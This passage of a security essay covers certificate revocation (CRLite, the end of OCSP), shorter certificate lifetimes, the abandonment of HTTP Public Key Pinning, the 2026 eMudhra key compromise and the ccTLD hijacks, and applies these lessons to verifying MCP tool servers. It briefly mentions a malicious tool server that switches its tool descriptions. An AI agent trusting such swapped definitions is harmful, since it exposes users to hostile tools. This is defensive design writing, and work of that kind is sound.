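On 31 October 2024 there were 903 million live certificates, of which 8.7 million were revoked. With *k* = 6, the first filter takes about 52 million bits and wrongly flags about 14 million good certificates. The second filter needs one bit for each of the 22.7 million certificates flagged, including the revoked ones, which brings the total to about 9.4 MB. Schanck reduced this to 7.0 MB by treating each issuer separately, which helps because revocation is much more common at some CAs than at others.

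Firefox downloads a full set every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours, which average about 300 kB a day. Schanck estimated that this would rise to 493 kB a day with updates every six hours and fall to 150 kB a day with updates every two days.

In tests with an early-release version of Firefox, CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks. It missed 5% because the certificates were outside the downloaded set, probably new ones or ones from private CAs, and 2% because users had not downloaded a set. New certificates can be missing because CT logs don't publish entries immediately. A mass revocation would also make the download larger. Schanck considered a CA with 180 million certificates that had to revoke 14 million of them, a week's worth. Its share of the full set would grow from 0.29 MB to 10.6 MB.

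Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, in April 2025, and planned to stop OCSP queries for ordinary website certificates in Firefox 142. As CRLite handled more revocation checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla later rolled CRLite out to Firefox for Android, according to its bug tracker.

Meanwhile, CAs were shutting down their OCSP responders. Let's Encrypt shut down its responder on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as CRLs. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*, suspected that the approaching shutdown had prompted Mozilla to finish CRLite. Google Trust Services, Google's CA, postponed the end of its OCSP service to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*OCSP Support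 Update*, 2025). CAs no longer have to offer OCSP, but they still publish CRLs, which browser makers collect and compress.

### Shorter lifetimes

Revocation matters less when a certificate expires soon. In April 2025 CAs and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a public website certificate from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five CAs voted for the change, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five CAs abstained and none opposed it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that CRLs and OCSP "do not adequately protect relying parties", meaning the people and software that depend on certificates, but calls expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

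The table shows the schedule, which also appears in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. The last column is a simple estimate of how long a stolen key stays useful if nobody notices the theft. It assumes the theft is equally likely at any point in the certificate's life and the site doesn't reuse the key.

| Issue date | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
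| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

The 200-day limit on certificate lifetimes is now in force. DigiCert caps its certificates at 199 days and will lower the cap to 99 on 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt is shortening lifetimes faster than the rules require. It scheduled an optional 45-day certificate for May 2026, and its default lifetime will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and again a year later.

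Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. On the same assumptions, a thief could use a stolen key for 80 hours on average. These certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. They suit operators who have fully automated renewal, since others would have to renew by hand every few days.

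All of this depends on the site changing its key when it renews. Certificates are public, so if the site gets a new certificate for the same key, a thief who has copied the key can use the new certificate too.

The ballot also shortens how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. The limit was 398 days, is 200 days as of July 2026 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026), and will eventually fall to 10. Without this change, a former owner of a domain could keep getting short-lived certificates for it based on an old check.

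### What an agent host could copy

A host that connects to a remote tool server over HTTPS could, like a browser, check the server's TLS certificate with CRLite. Mozilla says it designed CRLite for other internet clients to adopt, and its code is free to use. Insufficient Coffee (2020), a blog post about using an early version from the command line, describes a client as "not particularly difficult" to write. The host would need to download CRLite's updates and use another check for certificates CRLite doesn't cover, including any from a company's private CA.

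Schanck calculated that a smaller feed, limited to key compromises, would take only 4.8 kB a day, although missing revocation reasons would still be a problem. With either feed, CRLite covers only the TLS certificate, so the host can't use it to learn that a signer has withdrawn its approval of the tool server.

For approvals, a plain list pushed to hosts would probably be enough. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 38 bytes per CRL entry, so a list of 10,000 withdrawn approvals would take about 380 kB even without compression. The list should be signed with a different key from the one that signs approvals, because otherwise a thief with that key could publish a list that leaves out withdrawn approvals. It also needs a date and a sequence number so that hosts can reject old copies and detect when updates have stopped. A second, much shorter list could block signers' keys, as OneCRL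 does for intermediate certificates.

Like a browser, a host with an out-of-date revocation list has to decide whether to fail open. But a host in a data centre never has to get through a captive portal, and it can download the list well before it needs it. Refusing a call may still halt a task, so the host could allow a weather lookup with a day-old list but refuse a payment unless the list is less than an hour old. Browsers couldn't do this because they can't easily tell which page loads matter.

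Stapling might work better for agents than it did on the web. The tool server would present a freshness statement, a short-lived signed message confirming that its approval still stands, and the host would reject any server that didn't present one. A new scheme can require this from its first version, whereas Must-Staple depended on existing browsers and servers adding support one by one. The protocol would need a way to carry the statement, which MCP doesn't currently provide, and the server software would have to avoid the stapling flaws in Apache and Nginx.

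A longer statement lifetime lets servers tolerate longer signer outages but delays the effect of revocation. If a statement lasts 24 hours and the server fetches a new one every 12, the signer can be offline for up to 12 hours without any server losing access, but a server whose approval the signer has withdrawn can keep working for up to 24 hours. Most of the OCSP outages that Chung and colleagues recorded would have gone unnoticed under those settings.

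Short-lived approvals have a similar effect without a separate freshness statement, but the signer has to keep its approval key online to renew them. An intruder can then abuse the key, as happened at DigiNotar, where staff had left keys active for routine signing. With freshness statements, the approval key can stay offline while a lesser key signs the daily statements. A thief who takes the lesser key can prolong existing approvals but can't create new ones.

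A live query for each connection is the least attractive option to copy. The queries would tell the signer which tool servers a company's agents use and when, and would make all those agents depend on the signer's server being up. Speed is a lesser objection, because a few hundred milliseconds matter little to an agent that is already waiting for a model.

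## HTTP Public Key Pinning and why browsers dropped it

Revocation starts after something has gone wrong, and every browser then has to be notified. Pinning instead has a client store a key, or the hash of one, in advance and require it on later connections. A browser that already has a list of a site's keys can reject a forged certificate without being notified, even if a trusted CA signed it. From 2015, any website could give browsers such a list through HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP). Within five years, Chrome and Firefox had both dropped it, largely because a site could easily lock out its own visitors.

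### How the header worked

Three Google engineers, Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, defined a header that a site sends along with its pages:

    Public-Key-Pins: max-age=5184000;
        pin-sha256="<hash of key A>";
        pin-sha256="<hash of key B>"

Each pin is a SHA-256 hash of a public key. It doesn't cover the rest of the certificate, so the site can renew the certificate for the same key without breaking the pin. The `max-age` value is how long, in seconds, the browser should keep the pins after the latest visit. Here it is 60 days, which the standard suggests as a reasonable upper limit.

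On the next visit, the browser validates the certificate as usual, then hashes every key in the chain and checks that at least one hash matches a stored pin. If none matches, the browser ends the connection and doesn't let the user override the error.

A browser accepts a certificate chain if any key in it matches a pin, so a site can pin its own key, its CA's intermediate or its CA's root. Pinning only its own keys protects the site against any CA that certifies an impostor's key, but if the site loses those keys, browsers that have stored the pins will reject it. Pinning a CA's key lets the site replace its own key freely, but browsers would still accept a fraudulent certificate from that CA.

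A browser stores the pins only if at least one matches the current chain and at least one does not. The unmatched pin is the backup, which should be the hash of a spare key that the operator keeps offline. Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* pointed out that the browser treats any hash missing from the chain as a backup and doesn't check that such a key exists.

The browser has no pins on its first visit to a site, so an attacker with a forged certificate can still intercept that visit. This arrangement is called trust on first use.

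### A shop that loses both keys

Suppose an online shop pins keys A and B for 60 days and stores both private keys on one server. On 1 June the server's disk fails, and the shop has no other copy of the keys. The same afternoon the shop gets a valid certificate for a new key, C.

New customers notice nothing, and neither do customers who last visited before 2 April, because their pins have expired. Everyone else gets an error page until 60 days after their last visit. A customer who last visited on 17 April can return on 16 June, while one who last visited on 31 May has to wait until 30 July. The shop's most regular customers therefore wait longest. If last visits were spread evenly over the 60 days, half of the affected customers would still be waiting on 1 July.

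The shop can do very little about this. It can send a header with a `max-age` of zero to delete the pins, but the browser accepts that header only over a connection that has passed the pin check.

Theft is different from loss, since the shop still has its keys. If a thief copies only A, the shop switches to B and sends a new header that lists B and a fresh spare. But a browser that hasn't visited since the switch still has A among its pins, and will accept the thief's copy of A if it accepts the old certificate. The shop therefore still has to revoke that certificate, which is difficult. If the thief copies B as well, the shop must choose between continuing to use stolen keys and locking customers out. HPKP defended against bad CAs but did little about a site's own stolen key.

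Even for a planned key change, an operator using a 60-day pin has to publish the new key's hash 60 days before using the key, so that every unexpired set of pins contains it. Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016) warned that a site that rotates its keys too quickly may leave some earlier visitors without a valid pin.

### Smashing Magazine, October 2016

Smashing Magazine, a site for web designers, made this mistake when its certificate was about to expire. Its header listed three pins with a `max-age` of a year. Biilmann reports in *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* that the staff created a certificate with a new key, replaced one of the three pins with the new key's hash, and deployed the certificate and the new header together.

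The new header was correct, but returning visitors' browsers checked the connection against the old pins before reading the header. The new key wasn't among those pins, so most returning visitors with a modern browser saw a security warning from 21 to 25 October. The staff couldn't go back to the old certificate because it had expired.

A key doesn't expire with its certificate, however, so a CA could issue a new certificate for the old key. The SSL Store's *Industry Experts Agree* attributes the recovery to luck, because the magazine's web host had kept a copy of the key. The header contained two other pins throughout. A backup pin is useful only if the staff can find its key and know how to deploy it, which is why Evans and colleagues advised operators to practise switching to the backup key.

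### How few sites used it, and how many got it wrong

In March 2016 Netcraft found HPKP headers on fewer than 4,100 certificates, or 0.09% of those in its survey. About a third had errors that disabled pinning. A quarter of the servers listed only one pin, so browsers ignored the header because it had no backup pin. Some operators had mistyped the hash name, for example as "SHA245", and around 70 sites set pin lifetimes as short as five or ten seconds.

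Most of these errors did no damage, because a browser ignores a header it can't use. But the browser gave no visible sign of this, so many operators probably believed they had protection they didn't have. Errors like Smashing Magazine's are less common but much worse, because the browser accepts the pins and enforces them against the real site.

Operators who pinned a CA's key depended on the CA's decisions about that key. More than 9% of sites using HPKP had pinned one Let's Encrypt intermediate, which Let's Encrypt replaced that same month. The replacement happened to use the same key, so the pins still worked.

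### Pins set by an intruder

HPKP could also hurt sites that had never used it. An intruder who took over a web server, even briefly, had enough control to get a certificate from an automated CA. The intruder could generate two keys, get a certificate for one and serve a header that pinned both. Every visitor's browser would store those pins. After the owner removed the intruder and restored the site, those visitors couldn't reach it for up to 60 days, because only the intruder had the keys their browsers required.

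Evans and colleagues described this attack, called hostile pinning, in the standard. An attacker could carry it out by breaking in, by using a forged certificate, or by having previously owned the domain. The attacker could then offer to sell the keys to the owner, which Helme calls RansomPKP in *I'm giving up on HPKP*. The standard's main protection is the cap on `max-age`, which limits how long the damage lasts. A lower cap would shorten the damage but leave infrequent visitors without pins most of the time.

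### Chrome and Firefox remove the header

On 27 October 2017 Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, proposed that Chrome drop the standard he had co-written. He gave three reasons:

- Site operators could not build a set of pins that was sure to work, because browsers trust different roots and CAs rearrange their chains.
- A site could make itself unusable.
- An attacker with a wrongly issued certificate could set hostile pins, although Palmer knew of no case, confirmed or rumoured.

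He also cited low use. A scan in August 2016 had found the header on only 375 of the million most popular sites.

Some developers objected that two years was too short a trial, and that a feature for a few high-risk sites doesn't need to be popular. The second objection was reasonable, but HPKP exposed every site's visitors to the risk of hostile pinning while benefiting only a few hundred popular sites. That benefit didn't justify the risk, even though nobody had yet seen such an attack. Palmer replied that refusing the connection outright was both HPKP's strength and its weakness, and that "people don't want to brick their sites".

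Chrome's developers first planned to remove support for the pinning header in version 67, in May 2018, and later in version 69. They removed it in version 72, in January 2019, according to Keeler (2019). *Intent to unship*, the source of that date, announced in November 2019 that Firefox, whose version 72 was then in development, would also remove support. Safari and Edge had never supported the header.

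### Pins that browser makers kept

Both browsers kept a different kind of pin, which the browser maker builds in. Chrome's pins for Google's own sites exposed the DigiNotar forgery in 2011. Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017) credits these pins with helping to reveal in 2012 that the Turkish CA TURKTRUST had mistakenly issued a certificate with the powers of a CA.

Built-in pins avoid most of HPKP's problems. They apply from the first visit, and an intruder on a web server can't add to them. Google runs both the sites and the browser, so it can send Chrome a new pin before changing a key and correct mistakes through browser updates, which don't depend on the broken connection. Replying to Palmer, Apple's Maciej Stachowiak gave this as the reason Safari used a built-in list but not the header, which he called "too much of a footgun".

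These lists need upkeep. When DigiCert took over Symantec's certificate business, Yahoo had to change its pins in Chrome, or they might have stopped working. Much of the upkeep is now automatic. For example, a program submitted Chromium's *Automatic update from google3* (2024), which changes the pin files. Chrome's list can also name forbidden keys, and Chromium accepts a chain only if it contains a permitted key and no forbidden one. Browsers that have gone too long without an update stop enforcing the whole list, since out-of-date pins might block a genuine site.

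The lists can't serve the whole web, though. Firefox's list included Mozilla's own sites and those of Google, Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox and Tor. Keeler admitted that this favours some sites over others, which was one reason Mozilla had hesitated to remove HPKP. Even so, no outside site operator had asked to join the list in two and a half years.

### What Certificate Transparency replaced

Palmer expected CT to replace pinning. CT addresses one weakness of HPKP, which reported a forged certificate only if a browser with the site's pins encountered it and the site had asked for reports. With CT, a site's owner can find a forged certificate in the public logs before any visitor encounters it. CT also doesn't make visitors depend on a particular key, so losing a key can't lock them out.

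But a browser with the right pins rejects a forged certificate immediately, whereas Certificate Transparency only helps the domain owner notice it. As one of Palmer's critics objected, browsers without pins keep accepting the forgery until a revocation reaches them.

Keeler recommended another partial substitute, a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for a domain. Many more sites use these records than ever used HPKP, and a mistake in one can't lock out visitors. However, the CA itself checks the record before issuing a certificate, so an intruder who controls the CA's signing system, as at DigiNotar, can skip that check.

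Dropping pinning was still a good trade for most websites, because they all have to replace keys and few will ever face a forged certificate. But sites whose users could be arrested if someone reads their mail lost protection that CT doesn't replace.

### Pinning a signer or a tool

An agent host can pin a signer's public key, a tool server's key or a hash of a tool's definition. All three raise the problem Smashing Magazine faced, which is how to change the pin when the key or definition has to change.

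A company that manages its own hosts is in much the same position as Google with Chrome. If its hosts all pin one signer, it can send them the hash of a spare key and wait until every host has reported its pins before relying on the spare. Twice a year it can have the spare sign a few real approvals to check that the hosts accept them. It can also copy HPKP's report-only mode, in which the browser reported a mismatch but let the connection proceed, to find errors before they stop any work. Pinning is sensible under these conditions, and a fixed trust root like the one in Metere's design is a pin of this kind.

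The company must be able to change the pins without using the pinned key. If hosts accept a new pin list only when the pinned key has signed it, the company can't recover from losing that key, and anyone who steals it can replace the list.

The operator of a public tool server has none of these advantages. It doesn't know who has pinned its key, can't send those hosts a new pin and won't hear about most failures. A host that stored the key on first use may have stored an intruder's key instead, and will then refuse the real server. Browser users could complain or try another browser, but an agent working overnight may stop.

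Hashes of tool definitions are even harder to pin than keys, because definitions change far more often. If the operator of the weather server adds an optional field for temperature units, every host that pinned `get_weather` detects a mismatch. This looks the same as the mismatch caused when the malicious WhatsApp demonstration server switched descriptions. If the host asks a person each time, that person will probably get used to clicking "approve", much as Palmer feared that false alarms would wear users out.

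For public servers, it is safer to pin a signer and accept any new definition that the signer has approved. Ordinary updates then go through, and the operator can replace its own key by getting a new approval. However, a thief with the signer's key can approve a hostile definition too. A host could keep hash pins for the few tools where a hostile definition would do the most harm, such as those that make payments, and have someone read the new definition before the agent uses it.

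## The eMudhra key compromise and the country-domain hijacks of 2026

After browser makers dropped pinning, they relied on CT and their own block lists to deal with forged certificates. Two incidents in autumn 2026 tested that arrangement. In late September attackers took over three country-code domains and obtained valid certificates for some of Google's sites. In October a researcher showed that anyone could recover the private keys of eight intermediates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, from its public certificates. Browsers coped well both times. Much other software, including many of the programs that run agents, uses neither CT nor block lists.

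### How eMudhra certified the wrong keys

On 30 April 2025 eMudhra's staff held a key ceremony, a scripted procedure for generating CA keys, to create 24 intermediates, according to Cisco Talos' *Compromised eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026). They planned to move some of the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers with rules about where their data may be held. The script therefore had them rehearse the move by encrypting each new private key for transport, decrypting it and loading it back into the hardware security module.

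According to eMudhra's statements, quoted in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026), the original keys were sound, but a flaw in the script meant that the rehearsal left a second, much weaker set of keys in the module under the same labels. Staff then used the weak keys by mistake when they requested certificates for eight intermediates. eMudhra signed those requests and also sent them to Sectigo, another CA, which cross-signed the same keys.

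Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) attributes the compromise, unexplained in early news reports, to insufficient randomness. Outsiders could work out the private keys without stealing them. A hardware module can't prevent that, although it stops intruders from copying keys. Either CA could have caught the mistake by testing the public keys before signing, since the researcher later needed only those keys.

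eMudhra may also have had an earlier warning. In June 2025, after an email from Sectigo, it reported that it had signed the revocation lists of six intermediates with the wrong key (Mozilla Bugzilla (2025)). Two keys under one label could cause that fault, and Mozilla Bugzilla's *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026) links to the earlier report.

### From the researcher's report to the first blocks

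The researcher, who went by Wayne, signed a short message with each of the eight private keys. Browser makers could check the signatures against eMudhra's certificates, so Wayne could prove the compromise without sending anyone the keys.

Chrome's root programme received the report at 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October and had a block in place by 19:45, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). Mozilla received it at 20:06 and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. eMudhra acknowledged the report at 21:28 and had revoked all eight certificates by 09:38 the next morning, according to The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026).

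These hours are a tiny part of the exposure window, nearly all of which passed before the problem was detected. Anyone could have recovered the keys as soon as the certificates existed, about 535 days before the report.

The CT logs held no website certificate from the compromised intermediates before Chrome's block, so nobody had used one against a browser that enforces CT during those 535 days. No such record exists for other software. Cisco Talos had seen no misuse by 21 October, but this is weak evidence because a forged certificate shown to a single server program may leave no trace that a security company would see.

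The decision to block the affected intermediates was unusually easy. eMudhra said it had issued no customer certificates from them, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). If so, blocking them broke no websites, and browser makers did not have to weigh security against disruption, as they had with DigiNotar.

### Time to protection, by client

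Mozilla engineer Dennis Jackson's site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) lists block dates and fixed software. The table combines this information with the times that the browser makers, Microsoft and the Go team gave. Delays run from when Chrome received the report. For software that needs an update, the table shows when a fix became available, and many users will have installed it later.

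| Client | Form of protection | Available | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Block list sent to browsers | 17 October, 19:45 UTC | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Firefox | Block list sent to browsers | 17 October, 22:59 UTC | 4 hours 54 minutes |
| Apple devices | Block by Apple | 19 October | about 2 days |
| Go | Versions 1.27.3 and 1.26.10, then a rebuild of each program | 20 October, 02:13 UTC | 2 days 8 hours |
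| Microsoft platforms | Block by Microsoft | 20 October | about 3 days |
| Windows machines kept offline | Update to download and install by hand | 26 October | about 9 days |
| Python's certifi root list | Version 2026.10.19 | 19 October or later | more than a day |
| Node.js | Versions 22.23.4, 24.22.1 and 26.12.1 | 19 October or later | more than a day |
| Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora, Arch and Alpine Linux | New root-list packages | 19 October or later | more than a day |
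| FreeBSD's root list, Bun | Pending on Jackson's site, dated 20 October | – | – |

Mozilla and its partners told the operators of other root lists about the problem on 19 October, two days after the browsers were safe. Keeping the news quiet over the weekend gave attackers less time to exploit the problem, but software makers with no block list of their own started responding late as a result.

The secret didn't last long, because Firefox's block list is public. Outside researchers noticed the eight new entries and worked out the reason, and one of them alerted the Go team 45 minutes before Mozilla did. Attackers can also learn where to look from a public block list, so new entries protect the list's users immediately but put everyone else at greater risk.

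### Why Chrome blocked the keys and not the certificates

Because of the cross-signing, each compromised key had two certificates, one from eMudhra and one from Sectigo that led to Sectigo's AAA Certificate Services root. If a thief used one of these keys to sign a certificate for a bank's website, a browser could validate it by either route.

A client that rejected only eMudhra's own certificates would therefore still accept the forgery if it trusted the AAA root. Removing eMudhra's root would leave the same gap. (Mozilla and Microsoft had to close an equivalent gap after DigiNotar was compromised.) Removing the AAA root as well would close the gap, but the client would then also reject every unrelated certificate that depends on that root.

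Chrome avoided this by listing hashes of the public keys. The block applies to any certificate that contains one of those keys, whoever signed it, including certificates nobody has found yet. Go's patch works the same way. Microsoft had to withdraw an AAA cross-signed certificate in addition to six eMudhra roots. Jackson's site offered test addresses for both routes so operators could check whether their software still accepted either.

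A scheme for approving tool servers should copy Chrome here. If two signers have approved the same server key and a thief steals it, a host that withdraws only one approval will still accept the thief through the other.

### Why Mozilla removed a root for people who don't use Firefox

Mozilla had protected Firefox users by Saturday night. On 20 October it also removed eMudhra's root from NSS, the cryptographic library that holds Mozilla's root list. Jackson explained in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Firefox didn't need this change. Mozilla made it for other users of its root list, who don't receive OneCRL, Mozilla's list of blocked intermediate certificates.

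Many Linux distributions and programming tools copy Mozilla's list of roots because compiling and auditing their own would be a lot of work. They get the keys to accept but not the list of keys to refuse. They can therefore reject an intermediate only by dropping the root above it, which also rejects every sound certificate under that root. Jackson warned that some servers would stop working for these users until the servers' operators moved to new certificate chains.

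Other operators were told they needed to do nothing if their clients reliably check revocation and fail closed, because eMudhra had revoked the certificates. Those who could block individual intermediates were advised to do so immediately, and everyone else to consider removing the roots. Very few clients check revocation that strictly, so eMudhra's prompt revocation protected almost nobody the block lists didn't already cover.

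### Why Go programs on Linux needed a rebuild

Go, a programming language widely used for servers and cloud tools, includes a certificate verifier in its standard library. According to the Go team's *Our Response To The eMudhra Key Disclosure Incident*, Go programs on Windows and macOS leave certificate verification to the operating system. Linux has no common service for this and no uniform way to check revocation, so Go uses its own verifier there.

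The Go compiler copies the library into each program it builds, so installing the new version of Go on a server does not fix the programs already running there. The developer of each program has to rebuild it with a fixed version of Go, and whoever runs the program has to install the new build.

The Go team released a fix about seven and a half hours after it learned of the problem at 11:45 Pacific time on 19 October. It had a patch by 14:00 and published the release at 19:13, using for the first time an urgent procedure that skips the usual advance notice. But a Go program stays exposed until somebody deploys a rebuilt copy, and for a neglected internal tool that may never happen. Cisco Talos mentions Docker, Kubernetes, Terraform and Prometheus as the kind of software at stake, and together these run a large share of the world's cloud services.

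Updating the machine's root list can also protect a Go program, since the verifier normally reads the system's roots. This protection is weaker in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs, often including a copy of the root list from when the container was built. Updating the host machine doesn't update that copy.

### The two code-signing keys

Six of the compromised intermediates could sign certificates for websites. The other two could sign certificates that software publishers use to sign programs. Chrome didn't need to block these two, because it rejects website certificates issued by an intermediate restricted to code signing. Microsoft blocked them because Windows checks signatures on programs.

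Someone with either key could have issued a certificate in a software company's name and signed malware with it. Browsers require CT logging only for website certificates, so the clean logs don't show whether anyone misused the code-signing keys.

These keys matter for agents that call local tool servers, because Microsoft's plan for Windows relied on code signing to establish who made a server. A forged publisher certificate would have passed that check without any break-in at the publisher, and the publisher's staff would have had no reason to suspect anything.

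### What an agent host checks when it connects

The MCP project publishes official software kits in TypeScript, Python, Go, Rust and several other languages. A host built with one of them generally connects to remote tool servers through Node.js or its language's own TLS libraries, which by default check neither revocation nor CT. For 18 months, a typical host would therefore have accepted a forged certificate for any tool server, and nothing would have appeared in a public log.

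The list of emergency fixes on Jackson's site supports this. Node.js, Go, Python's certifi and two Rust certificate libraries all needed new versions before they would reject the compromised intermediates. So did pip and uv, which developers use to download Python packages, including local tool servers. The list also includes Electron, which packages Chrome's engine for desktop programs such as Visual Studio Code, an editor that can act as an MCP host. Chrome was safe within two hours, but Electron needed its own releases, which the maker of each desktop program then had to adopt.

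Suppose an attacker had recovered one of the keys in 2025 and could divert a host's traffic. With a forged certificate for the weather server's domain, the attacker could have posed as that server without stealing the server's key. If a signer had approved the server by domain name alone, the host would have accepted the impostor. An approval that also named the server's public key would have stopped this, provided the host checked that key against the one used in the connection.

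Diverting traffic is still difficult, and more so inside a data centre than on a café's wireless network. This probably kept the risk to most server-side agents low. Hosts on developers' laptops don't have this protection, because people also use laptops on public networks.

A browser must be able to open any site, so it has to trust dozens of CAs, but a company whose agents call twenty known tool servers could configure its hosts to trust only the CAs those servers use. A host that had never trusted the eMudhra and AAA roots would have been safe throughout, without an update. However, this setup would cause an outage whenever a tool server changed CA without warning. The company could reduce that risk by asking its suppliers for notice and by allowing two or three widely used CAs from the start.

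An easier precaution is to keep an inventory of which root list each program uses. In October 2026 many operators had to find out during an emergency which programs used the system's root list and which carried their own. Agent software makes this harder, because one host may start a Node.js server, a Python server and a Go server on the same machine, each with a different list.

### eMudhra leaves the business

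On 22 October eMudhra announced that it would stop selling public website certificates, which it said brought in about 1% of its revenue. Its shares fell 20%, according to *eMudhra to exit SSL/TLS certification business following security vulnerability, shares plummet* (Malik, 2026). The company blamed social media for scrutiny "out of proportion to SSL/TLS's place in our business", as quoted in *eMudhra 中間 CA 鍵の危殆化と Go の対応* (Spiegel, 2026).

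The company also said it had handled the incident diligently and revoked the certificates within 14 hours of discovery. The timeline supports the 14-hour figure, at least when counted from eMudhra's acknowledgement of the report. The company's conduct afterwards angered the browser makers. On 23 October Mozilla said that eMudhra had not answered questions sent three days earlier, and Chrome's root programme made a similar complaint. The company apologised for the flaw on 26 October and promised an independent review, for which it hired KPMG.

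By then eMudhra was losing its place in the root programmes. Chrome was removing one of its roots, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (2026), and iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more of the company's intermediates had been revoked. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove the ten remaining eMudhra roots from 16 November. Customers whose sites had to work on Windows had 25 days from the exit announcement to find another CA, whereas Symantec's customers had many months.

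A company that signs tool servers could leave just as abruptly. If signing is a sideline, the company may decide that closing the service is cheaper than answering an investigation. Servers approved only by that company would then need a new signer quickly.

### Valid certificates for the wrong people

eMudhra's failure lay in its keys. In the September hijacks, every key and every CA worked as intended, and attackers still came away with certificates for Google's domains.

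To get an ordinary website certificate, an applicant proves control of the domain, for example by placing a value chosen by the CA in the domain's DNS records. Those records depend on the registry that runs the domain's ending, such as .gh for Ghana. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), attackers compromised the operators of .gh, .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), changed DNS records, requested certificates and passed the CAs' checks. Google said it had no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong.

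The Australian outlet iTnews counted 32 certificates by comparing CT logs with Chrome's block list. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* relays that count and notes that nobody has independently reproduced it. The attackers obtained most of the certificates in each hijack within about 90 minutes. They used Let's Encrypt and Sectigo's ZeroSSL service, and iTnews also found one certificate from Cloudflare's CA. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* traced the ones for Google and YouTube addresses:

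| Ending | Issued | Revoked | Days until revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 22 September | 26 September | 4 |
| .sl | 25 September | 1 October (ZeroSSL's on 26 September) | 6 (ZeroSSL's: 1) |
| .as | 27 September | 1 October | 4 |

Google wrote on 6 October that it had learned of the hijacks the previous week. The first revocations came earlier, so somebody evidently knew about the .gh certificates by 26 September. The attackers still took over .as the next day. CT made all these certificates public almost immediately, but even Google, which helped invent CT, seems to have needed days to act on the entries for its lesser-known domains.

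Once Google knew about the certificates, it blocked them in Chrome and had the CAs revoke them so that other clients could reject them. It then searched the logs for other victims and blocked their certificates too. A client that checks neither revocation nor a block list would have accepted all of these certificates until they expired. After the registries recovered, though, the attackers would still have needed a way to divert that client's traffic.

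Google advised domain owners to monitor CT logs for every domain they hold, including parked ones, and to publish DNS records that restrict which CAs may issue certificates for them. Monitoring would have helped here, but the DNS records probably would not have, because an attacker who controls a domain's DNS can remove them before applying for a certificate.

### What control of a domain proves to a tool registry

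A tool registry, a directory where hosts find tool servers, must decide who may publish under a company's name. Control of the company's domain is an attractive test because checking it is easy and automatic. But the test only establishes who controls the domain's DNS at one moment, so a hijacker can pass it. In the September hijacks, someone other than Google briefly controlled the DNS for a Google domain.

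The damage could also outlast a forged certificate. Suppose a bank publishes its tool server under a .sl domain. An attacker takes control of .sl for 90 minutes, passes the registry's domain check and registers a new publishing key in the bank's name. After the operators of .sl regain control, any certificate obtained in the attack will expire within months, but the publishing key may have no expiry date, and the attacker no longer needs the domain to use it. Hosts will treat every update signed with that key as coming from the bank.

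To narrow this gap, a registry can require a signature from a name's existing key before it accepts a new one, and have a person review cases where the publisher has lost that key. It can notify the existing publisher through a contact outside the domain, since whoever controls a domain's DNS can also redirect its email. It can also repeat the domain check after a delay. In September, a week's delay would have lasted longer than the slowest revocation in the table, and the owners would have had a chance to object by then.

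These measures don't help with a name that nobody has claimed before, because the registry has no earlier key to compare and no contact to warn. The main defences are then a delay and a public log of new claims. For tools that move money or read private files, the registry or the signer should also confirm the company's identity without relying on DNS, for example by calling a telephone number listed in an official company register.

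## The Update Framework and recovery from stolen signing keys

A registry can require a signature from a publisher's existing key before it accepts a new one, but that check fails if someone has stolen the existing key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes how, in August 2008, an intruder broke into the server on which the Linux distributor Fedora signed its packages and may have obtained the key. Fedora sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old one, but anyone who had stolen the old key could have sent a different replacement in the same way. Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux distributor, got the company's signing hardware to sign malicious copies of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. The key stayed in the hardware, but Red Hat had no secure way to make its customers' machines reject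 the signed packages.

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to survive the theft of signing keys. It grew out of the updater for Tor, the anonymity network. TUF divides the work of a single signing key among several, so a thief who steals one can do only limited harm and the owners can use another to revoke it.

### Four roles

A role in TUF is a set of keys with a threshold, the number of those keys that must sign. The Update Framework's specification requires four:

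- The root role signs a list of the keys and thresholds for every role, including itself. Its keys stay offline, and the client software ships with a copy of the list.
- The targets role signs the list of files that clients may install, with each file's size and hash. It can delegate part of the list, for example by letting a developer sign for one library.
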